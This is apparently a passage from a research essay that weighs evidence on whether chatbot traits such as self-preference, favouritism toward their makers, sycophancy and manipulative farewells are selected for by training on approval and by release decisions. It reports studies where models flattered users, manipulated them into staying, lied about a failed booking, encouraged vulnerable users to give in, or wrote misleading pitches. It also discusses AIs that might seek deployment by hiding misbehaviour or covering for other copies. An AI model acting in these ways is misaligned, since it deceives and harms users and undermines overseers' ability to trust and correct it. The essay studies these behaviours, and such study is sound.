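A preference for one particular model would do more to increase that model's use. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight models. In many of the experiments, the model got a list of good and bad words and had to write one of two names after each. On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Gemini's in 98% of its answers. Through the developer API, it did so in 53%, about what chance would give.

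The likely reason is that the website adds hidden instructions telling the model that it is ChatGPT. When the researchers added one line saying so, the preference returned, with 94% of answers favouring GPT. When they told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, only 0.2% of its answers favoured GPT. Models also preferred an invented chatbot, "Kingo", when the researchers gave them that name.

The effect also appeared in more serious decisions, though it was smaller. Two models rated a security product, a medical chatbot, and a job candidate who had praised one chatbot and dismissed another. In 20 of 24 comparisons, they gave a higher rating to the option that matched their identity at the time. The differences were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and telling the models to be neutral hardly reduced them.

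Newer models show this kind of bias less uniformly. In a test from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user mentions a possible investment in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results don't rank the models fairly.

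They also had coding agents grade answers that all came from one model but were labeled with different models' names. Claude Code scored answers higher under the name Claude Opus 3 than under GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Asking the agents to rate fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. This test is probably the closest to a decision about which model to copy, since a company might well use a model to help compare candidates.

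The favouritism seems to follow names rather than any resemblance between models. When models in Żatuchin's data compared descriptions of the same item, any preference for their own text was too small to detect. In the tests by Lehr and by Betley, a name was enough to shift the ratings. Unlike a parasite's genes, which help copies of themselves, GPT-4o will help Gemini if someone tells it that it is Gemini, so whoever writes the hidden instructions decides which product benefits.

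### Loyalty to the company

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories, using 25 questions. Some companies have worse scandals, and some models are more positive about everything. The study corrects for both by checking whether a company's models are unusually positive about stories involving that company. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (complete favouritism), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The study found no evidence of favouritism in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

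At all four companies whose models showed a measurable bias, the newest model tested was the least biased. Finke and Casper suggest that newer models may really be fairer, that they may be better at recognising tests, or that the pattern may be a coincidence. Betley and colleagues still found the bias in Claude Opus 4.8.

Older models varied even more. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, all released by 2024, with 660 prompts written to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour. On the brand-bias prompts, the models promoted their own maker's products in 29% of answers on average, ranging from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4. Because the prompts were meant to draw out the behaviour, these rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter it.

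A small bias could still matter when products are nearly equal. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave three models a choice between one well-known skincare brand and nine invented ones. When all the products had identical ratings, prices and descriptions, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. But a rating advantage of less than a tenth of a star was enough for an invented brand to win half the time. Nobody has run this experiment with AI products. If the result carries over, favouritism would decide many choices between two good models, but would rarely lead an AI to recommend a bad model over a good one.

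### Keeping people in the conversation

DarkBench also has a "user retention" category, on which the 14 models averaged 77%, from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. The name is misleading because the test measures whether a chatbot tries to befriend the user, especially by pretending to be more human than it is, and not whether users come back.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, did measure whether people stayed. They first examined six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. The researchers counted replies that used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user there:

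| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras at the time.

The team then tested some of these replies on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and got one of six replies at random. After a polite goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Clingy replies worked less well, but even "I exist solely for you, remember?" kept people for 42 seconds.

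The researchers' analysis suggests that people stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, and many of the participants who kept writing did so out of politeness. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three quarters of the users said again that they wanted to leave. The extra use seems unlikely to have benefited them.

### Signs of an adaptation

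Biologists make a similar judgment about infected animals. In 1995 Poulin proposed four signs that a change in a host's behaviour is an adaptation of the parasite. The change is complex, so it is unlikely to be an accident. It fits its apparent purpose, as when a cricket enters the water once the worm inside it is mature. Unrelated parasites have independently evolved the ability to cause it. It measurably raises the parasite's success.

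| Trait | Complexity | Fit to purpose | Independent origin | Measured gain in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for AI | Low | Poor, because rivals gain as much | Doubtful | None |
| Taste for AI text | Low | Poor, because the writer gains rather than the chooser | Doubtful | None |
| Favouring one's own name or maker | Low | Moderate, but it follows whatever name the model is given | Doubtful | None |
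| Making friends with users | Moderate | Plausible | Doubtful | None |
| Discouraging goodbyes | Moderate | Good, because it comes just as the user leaves | Possible | Longer chats, with an unknown effect on later use |

The first two signs are weaker evidence of selection in AI than in worms, because an employee could have written the instruction that produces a well-timed plea. Poor fit is more informative, because neither selection nor a competent designer is likely to produce a habit that helps rivals just as much.

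It is also hard to show that a trait arose independently in different chatbots, because most of them learned from much of the same text. Trabelsi and colleagues caution that, for this reason, the 11 models in their own results that all lean the same way are not 11 independent confirmations.

Even if a trait measurably increases a model's use, it could still be a by-product of selection for something else. To rule that out, an investigator needs the developer's records or an experiment that removes the suspected reward from training.

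### Which explanation fits which trait?

Praise for AI looks mostly like a by-product of enthusiastic training text. The degree estimates are good evidence for this, because overestimating how many certificates a college awarded in 2023 doesn't win a company customers. We would expect this bias if the models had learned a general association between AI and growth. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may strengthen the association, since people like ambitious and agreeable answers, but they did not test this.

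Usefulness explains part of the pattern. AI jobs did pay slightly more in the matched pairs, and a student may be glad to hear about AI careers. But exaggerating the pay difference doesn't help anyone who wants to know what a job pays.

Models' preference for AI text is probably also a by-product. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues showing that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. They may find another model's text more predictable than a person's.

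Deliberate design is a more serious possibility when the trait is loyalty to the company that makes the model. Finke and Casper consider that a company may intend this bias or cause it by accident, for instance by training on its employees' writing, or that the model may develop a goal of protecting the company. The published evidence is mixed. In its guidelines for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to be cautious about actions of its own that could harm the company's reputation, but also not to privilege the company's interests when it helps users. xAI's head of engineering acknowledged a change to Grok's hidden instructions that steered it away from sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A person decided to make that change, so selection isn't needed to explain it.

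Selection could make a model favour its maker by accident. If users rate confident and reassuring answers highly, and a company picks its releases by those ratings, a model that plays down its maker's scandals might be chosen. The favouritism scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the favouritism came from this or from training on employees' writing.

Design seems at least as likely as selection to explain the farewell messages. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so their makers have a motive to keep people chatting. De Freitas and colleagues describe the tactics as something the platforms exploit, but their audit recorded only the messages, not their origin. Users write many of the characters on Character.ai, and a character written as a jealous girlfriend will probably object when the user leaves, even if neither the company nor selection encouraged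 it. Flourish's score of zero shows at least that a companion app can do without such messages.

### Does the model want to be deployed?

A model might also promote itself because it has the goal of being used. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls AIs that are motivated to do well in training and evaluations "fitness-seekers". One kind, the "deployment influence-seeker", aims to be the model that does the work after release and to have its own patterns of thinking selected. The essay argues that training could produce such motives because they are simple and would lead to good scores on many tasks, though it describes its analysis as speculative.

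In this explanation, unlike the others, the model itself would have the goal of being deployed. Such a deployment-seeker would behave in whatever way it predicted would get it released. It might hide its misbehaviour, or cover for other copies, if it predicted that developers would withdraw a model that looked dangerous. So a model that doesn't openly promote itself could still be a deployment-seeker.

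The self-preference experiments provide little evidence of such a goal. GPT-4o favoured Gemini when told it was Gemini, but this doesn't rule out a goal of keeping its own weights in use, because a model with that goal would do the same if it sincerely believed it was Gemini. The word game is better evidence against a strategy, because the models favoured their own names even though their answers had no consequences. That looks more like a learned association between "me" and "good".

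A better test would change what deployment depends on. Researchers could tell a model that the company will release whichever version recommends itself least. The self-praise should mostly continue if it is only a habit, and stop if its purpose is to get the model deployed. An obedient model might also stop, because it infers that its developers want less self-praise, so researchers would need a second test in which the developers ask for one behavior but release depends on another.

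### The missing measurement

For almost all of these traits, nobody has published a measurement of whether they cause people to use the model more. The farewell experiment comes closest, but it only measured paid participants staying a few extra minutes at the end of one chat. In a later experiment by the same team, manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it.

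A rough calculation shows how easily that could cancel the gain. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a subscriber has 30 chats a month of 15 minutes each, or 450 minutes, and that 10% of subscribers quit each month. People said goodbye in only about 12% to 23% of the real conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, so assume six goodbyes a month. If a hook adds 80 seconds each time, the subscriber spends eight more minutes a month on the app, an increase of 1.8%. Expected total use is monthly use divided by the monthly quitting rate, so a rise in that rate from 10% to about 10.2% would cancel the gain.

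In principle, a company could settle this with a simple experiment: give a randomly chosen half of its users a version of the model that lacks the trait but is otherwise as similar as possible. It would then compare renewals, return visits and recommendations between the two groups over several months. It should also ask users whether they got what they came for, because a trait that raises use by helping people needs no remedy.

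The difficulty is that the experiment must be large. If about half of subscribers normally renew, it needs roughly 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point. Few university researchers could recruit that many, but a large AI company could enroll them from an afternoon's sign-ups and then wait for the renewals. If the trait being tested is general praise of AI, the company's own records would not be enough, because the extra use might go to a competitor. The researchers would have to track participants' use of all chatbots.

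## Test whether training on approval and engagement strengthens these traits

A survey of finished models can show that some flatter users or plead with them to stay, but not why. To find out whether approval or continued use strengthens these habits, researchers have to train or select models on those signals and compare them with models trained or selected without them. Several teams have done this, some with simulated users and some with very large numbers of real users.

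### How approval changes a model

Suppose people compare pairs of answers to questions about business plans. Both answers in a pair give the same advice, but one opens by calling the plan brilliant, and people pick that one 55% of the time (an invented figure).

The developer first fits a reward model, a second network that gives every answer a score. In the standard version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on *d*, the difference between their scores:

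P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

A preference of 55% corresponds to *d* = ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

The developer then trains the chatbot to raise its average score, with a penalty of strength *β* that discourages large departures from its earlier behaviour. If this training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of a praising answer by *e*^(*d*/*β*). With *β* = 0.1, the factor is about 7.4, so a chatbot that used to praise 20% of plans will praise 65%.

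After the release, users' reactions to the new model become data for the next round. If their taste for praise hasn't changed, a second round of the same strength raises the share to 93%. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, and people may tire of praise they hear every day. Still, a preference too slight to notice in one comparison can lead to praise in nearly every conversation.

A reward based on approval, like a record of return visits, doesn't show users' reasons. Helping users changes the reward only if it changes their ratings. If sound advice and empty praise each get a thumbs up 30% of the time, training favours neither, even if their effects on users are very different.

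Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, list several reasons why people may approve of answers that don't benefit them. People like answers that support their views. They usually react before they know how the advice worked out. They often can't see everything the chatbot did, especially when it uses other software for them. And a few people deliberately reward harmful answers.

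*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) uses "alignment myopia" to mean treating what people prefer in the moment as a guide to what benefits them over time. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models for users' well-being, adds that companies have a commercial reason to rely on momentary preferences, because retention goals and usage-based pricing also reward quick, pleasant exchanges, and that companies rarely measure what happens later.

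### Do people reward sycophancy?

Approval can strengthen sycophancy only if people rate sycophantic answers more highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, and ran two experiments on how 1,604 participants reacted to such answers. The journal version, published in *Science* in March 2026, gives the figure as 49% and adds a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants.

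The 49% covers three kinds of prompt. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions or plans 48% more than human advisers did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of statements about deception, illegal acts and other harmful behaviour.

The 49% figure seems to be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts is zero by construction and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The figure also leaves out answers that neither endorsed nor criticised the user's action. For a typical model, it counts only about 885 of the 3,027 answers to the general questions.

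In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the team had set up either to endorse their actions or to disapprove of them. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version felt about 1.0 point more in the right and were about 0.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers about 0.5 points higher and were about 0.6 points more willing to use the chatbot again.

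The two other experiments used written scenarios and found the same pattern. Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that a person had written the reply changed its effect on people's judgment of the conflict.

The rating gap is modest, but training can amplify it. If ratings follow a bell curve, the published margin of error suggests that a random participant from the sycophantic group would rate the answers higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time, slightly more than the 55% in the invented example.

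However, the alternative in these experiments was a chatbot that disapproved. Cheng and colleagues included no neutral version, partly because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. A tactful chatbot that explained both sides might have earned ratings as high as the flattering one. The experiments also measured whether people intended to return, not whether they did. And they don't show that approval made the 11 models sycophantic, since nobody trained a model.

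### Training on hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained models on reactions from real users. Users of Meta's AI chatbot can leave a heart on an answer, and they do so for about one in a thousand. The team trained a network on a million past answers to predict hearts. They then trained three versions of one chatbot, which differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

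| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 answers. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, which predicts expert annotators' choices, so it doesn't directly measure whether anyone got help.

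This experiment resembles the one in which virologists deleted and restored the *egt* gene. Only the weight on hearts differed, so it gives good evidence that the reward caused the changes. The heart-trained versions became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The network that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so this reward contained little information about accuracy.

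The farewells were an unwanted side effect. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so past answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. Training on this correlation made farewells more common, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who hadn't finished.

Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many closing questions such as "How can I help you further?" A reward for keeping the conversation going would presumably make these questions more common. So we can't tell whether training strengthens this habit just from knowing that a company trains on "user signals", because two signals that both seem to measure popularity can have opposite effects on it.

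More hearts do not necessarily mean more use. For each ten-percentage-point increase in how often new users gave hearts, their odds of being active in their second week were about 8% higher. But that is a correlation among users, and the experiment with the three versions counted hearts, not returning users. A chatbot that keeps saying goodbye could easily get more hearts even as people talk to it less.

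### Selecting for longer chats and returning users

An older experiment, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), did measure use, on the companion app Chai. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot produced several possible replies, usually four, and a small reward model picked the one to send. This is literally selection among variants, but the chatbot's weights were left unchanged, so the trait it favours lies in the reward model.

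The team trained three reward models on labels taken from users' behaviour. One predicted whether the user would keep writing after a reply, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third predicted both. The team gave each version of the chatbot to a separate group of new users for thirty days and compared it with the same chatbot without a picker.

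| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The replies that kept conversations going longest were not the best at bringing people back. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the first two rows is only suggestive. But it fits the earlier calculation about farewell messages, in which a small rise in cancellations could outweigh the extra minutes. Asking for a new reply is a sign of dissatisfaction, so part of the gain in retention may have come from giving people fewer bad replies.

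Retention is a much closer measure of a chatbot's fitness than a thumbs up, since a company has more reason to keep and copy a chatbot that people return to. But Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who return are enjoying themselves. Their measurements cannot distinguish users who enjoy the chatbot from lonely users who wanted to stop and didn't.

Meta later repeated this kind of selection over many generations. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained each version from the same published model, Llama 3.1, rather than from the previous version's weights. Traits could still pass from one version to the next through the training data. The team collected users' conversations with the latest version, generated several candidate answers at each point, and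 trained the next version on those the reward model scored highest.

The main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which of two answers was more engaging. The company chose training examples partly by predicting whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up. It then compared each new version with the previous one for a week on randomly chosen users.

Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased use. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them. This experiment comes closer than any other in this area to showing that training on engagement produces successive versions that people use more and more.

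Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its answers above its predecessor's in 70.7% of cases, an unusually high figure. Yet the people who used version 12 used it 2.9% less. Training had produced answers that the reward model scored highly but people didn't much like. Nie and colleagues now treat a figure above 65% as a warning sign. So an experiment that reports only a higher reward can't establish that people would use a model more, let alone that a company would copy it.

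It is hard to tell how much of the increase in use came from flattery, because the models also got better at following instructions (from 59.2% to 84.8%), which users presumably wanted. The main features the team tracked in the answers included length, emoji, positive sentiment, unnecessary refusals and "preachy" tone, but not sycophancy or whether users were better off. A model that becomes less preachy may be more pleasant and just as honest, or it may have stopped telling people things they needed to hear.

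### A vulnerable minority

Averages over all users can hide a behavior that affects only a few of them. Williams and colleagues repeatedly trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by a language model. In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use or violence. Most approved of responsible advice, but some approved only when the chatbot encouraged them to give in.

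Even when only 2% of users were of this second kind, the trained chatbot encouraged them while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It did so because adjusting to each user earns the highest average score. Suppose (with invented scores) that every user gives +1 to an answer they like and −1 to one they don't. A chatbot that is responsible with everyone averages 0.96, one that encourages everyone averages −0.96, and one that adjusts to each user averages 1.00. Having a large majority of users who prefer responsible answers therefore doesn't protect the minority if conversations contain clues about which kind of user is which.

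The clues in the main experiment were blatant, because the background text implied that certain users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. But the team reports that the result held when the text didn't mention gullibility. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users, probably because those tests rarely contain such clues.

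In another setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking software failed and they couldn't see that it had. The chatbot learned in training to claim that the booking had gone through. When the team used a second model to remove problematic conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk people out of travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather at their destination. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the data.

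These experiments show what models can learn from a reward, but they don't measure how often real users give such a reward. The team used simulated users, chose situations where it expected problems, and wrote the instructions that determined how those users reacted. It calls one of its settings unrealistic because users who took the chatbot's harmful advice had a good experience and rated later answers more highly. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. That result supports the general mechanism but not the targeting of vulnerable people.

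The experiments also measured only reward, not whether the simulated users would come back or whether a company would have released the model. After each training run, the team did evaluate the version with the highest reward, because they expected a developer to choose that one.

### Competing for sales, votes and attention

Sometimes the person who rewards a model isn't its user. A shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements cares about customers' reactions, so the habits that get the chatbot more work may harm the customers rather than the shop. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated three such situations. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 different people, who chose between competing messages.

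The team used two training methods. In the first, the models learned from the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the second, they also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table gives results for the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original, minus 50 percentage points. GPT-4o judged whether the messages contained misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for elections and social media).

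| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | False or misleading before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The first method changed every figure in the same direction. The paper's abstract gives more dramatic numbers, but its 6.3% increase in sales and 14% rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods, and its election figures combine results from different models.

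Some of the increases are also small in absolute terms. The 14% rise in Llama's misleading sales pitches is about three more per thousand, and the untrained model's rate varied more than that between repeated runs. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is much larger, from about 17 to 48 posts per thousand. One example of disinformation gives the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the source article said at least 78.

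Misrepresentation can't explain most of Llama's gain in sales. The trained version misled customers in 2.6% of its pitches. Even if each of those won a comparison it would otherwise have lost, they would account for only 2.6 of the 5.9 points. Unless GPT-4o missed many misleading pitches, the rest must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. Qwen became more misleading but gained almost nothing in sales, which suggests that the misrepresentation was a by-product of learning to write like an advertiser. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so in that case rewarding attention did not favour falsehood.

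El and Zou's results depend a good deal on the simulated audience. When they described its members by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies, misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in elections still rose. But disinformation in elections no longer rose on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

The simulated gain in sales carried over to people, at least in a survey. Real participants compared descriptions by the trained and untrained versions of Llama, and in 520 of 925 cases (56%) they said the trained version's description made them more likely to buy, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. But they didn't buy anything, so they never found out whether, for example, a smartwatch case advertised as silicone really was silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might recognise false claims and penalise them. The experiment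 also didn't test whether shops would adopt the trained model, though higher sales would give them a reason to.

### Asking for approval after the outcome

If people give feedback too early, a developer could ask for it later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a chatbot that advises shoppers. A language model played a customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customer could learn about three products only from the chatbot. The team scored the real benefit as −1 if the customer bought something that didn't meet the requirement and 0 if the customer bought nothing. A suitable purchase scored between 0 and 1, with a higher score the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product.

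When the customer gave a rating straight after the conversation, training steadily raised satisfaction while the real benefit fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products met requirements when they did not. In a second version, the customer saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase before giving a rating. Satisfaction and real benefit rose together, and the chatbot admitted when no product was suitable.

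The delay works because the customer no longer has to predict the outcome from what the chatbot said. A false claim about 8K resolution makes the purchase sound better, but it doesn't change the television that arrives. The simulated outcome must not depend on the chatbot's claims either, so the conversation can be left out of the input to the program that generates the outcome.

The effects extended beyond shopping to general tests of truthfulness, where the model trained on immediate ratings did worse than the original and the one trained on delayed ratings did better. In a study with real participants, the model trained on delayed ratings also led to better decisions and higher satisfaction. So approval and honesty don't have to conflict, and a developer who wants both may not need to give up on user feedback. The experiment didn't measure whether customers came back, though.

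Delayed ratings are easiest to use when the outcome arrives soon and people can recognise it. Someone who buys a television can check whether it has the resolution they wanted. But if a chatbot encourages someone not to apologise to a friend, that person may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship, and may feel just as sure a month later that they were right.

Denton and colleagues argue that developers should train models for long-term well-being, including people's skills, relationships, emotional health and sense of control over their lives. Their paper and *Position* argue for this training but do not test it. Penalising heavy use would be a crude way to do it, because the effects of heavy use differ between people. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that AI companions can reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have some friends, while other people become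 dependent on the companions.

A company could test this by training two copies of the same model, one on ratings at the end of each conversation and the other on what users say a month later about how the advice worked out. It would then compare renewals for the two copies and ask experts to judge how honest the answers were. A month might be too short to reveal some harms. In a year-long study of cancer specialists that Denton and colleagues describe, AI made them more productive at first, while their own expertise gradually declined.

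## Test whether release decisions and markets favour them

Training on approval can make a chatbot more flattering, but the flattery spreads only if a company releases that chatbot and people keep using it. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. During that time, OpenAI released one version so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later replaced GPT-4o, brought it back after protests, and then retired it despite a second campaign to keep it.

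### The candidate that users preferred

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o. Engineers tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined the promising ones into a candidate model. If the candidate passed the staff's own checks, the company gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. Staff compared these users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and usage with those of other users.

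OpenAI's April 2025 update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early view was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many versions of a ChatGPT update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH did best in A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway and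 finished the rollout on 25 April.

The candidate versions varied, users reacted to them differently, and the company released the winner to everyone. Users' reactions decided only between versions that had already done well on ability, and a pleasing manner should matter most in a choice like that.

The two accounts differ on how much the company knew. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, managers overruled a fairly specific warning. That affects who was responsible, but HH would have spread just as far if nobody had noticed anything.

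HH's release is still a single decision. To find out whether OpenAI's release decisions generally favoured sycophancy, an investigator would also need scores for the rejected models, to check whether the company tended to pick the more sycophantic of two equally able candidates. GPT-4o had only five major updates in its first year, so there are few decisions to check.

### What the rollback left in place

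Users complained about HH immediately. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributed the problem to paying too much attention to short-term feedback.

A version can win its A/B test and then cause an uproar because the test averages over everyone in it, whereas public complaints come from the people who feel most strongly. Most users may have mildly enjoyed HH's praise while a minority found it ridiculous and posted examples, such as a reply telling one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. The complaints don't show that people used HH less, but they made it embarrassing to keep, and so it lost its place.

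The version that OpenAI restored, called GG internally, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it was better than earlier versions at maths, science and coding. This resembles what geneticists call hitchhiking, in which a gene becomes common because it is linked to a useful one. When OpenAI withdrew the conspicuously flattering HH after a few days, hundreds of millions of people went back to GG, whose flattery was milder.

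### GPT-5 and the first protest

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. *Introducing GPT‑5* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them, and acknowledges that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction. This is evidence against the claim that companies always select for flattery, since OpenAI trained against a habit it knew some users liked.

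Users' reactions still influenced which model answered a question. GPT-5 came with a router, a program that sends each question to one of several models. OpenAI trains the router partly on which answers people prefer and when they switch models.

The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on the same day, and some protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 13% of the posts described dependence on GPT-4o for work, such as a creative business built around its style. About 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion, and 6% expressed both.

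The removal itself also angered people. Only 31 posts used words such as "forced" or "imposed", but about half of those demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Few people wrote about moving to another service. Lai argues this was because they saw their companion as part of OpenAI's system, so leaving would not have brought it back.

Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. It later said these users had wanted more time to move their work and had preferred the model's style and warmth. The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, a tiny number compared with ChatGPT's audience, but some of the protesters paid for subscriptions. In this case, users' attachment led the company to bring back a model it had decided to drop.

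### The second campaign fails

After the reprieve, OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT might still switch users who had chosen GPT-4o to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. This made the most attached users less likely to get the model they chose.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated in Fortune that this was about 100,000 people (*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026). The #keep4o campaigners objected that most of the people in OpenAI's total were free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o (*#keep4o Community Press Release*, 2026).

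That is a fair objection. If 5% of users paid (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of the paying users, who were the ones with the choice. About 98% of paying users would still have chosen something else on a typical day.

The campaign demanded that OpenAI restore the model, apologise, and publish a text-only version of its weights, and it threatened mass cancellations. Publishing the weights would have let anyone run and copy GPT-4o without the company's permission. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users were already using the original GPT-4o to train their own substitutes. These users were copying the model's habits, on a very small scale, because they were attached to them.

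Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the retirement in February. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only 2% of all the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. (Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model, to do the classifying.)

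OpenAI retired GPT-4o on schedule, but gave business and education customers seven more weeks to use it in custom chatbots they had built (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). A company can need that extra time to move its work to another model, even if no one there is fond of GPT-4o.

### Was this host manipulation?

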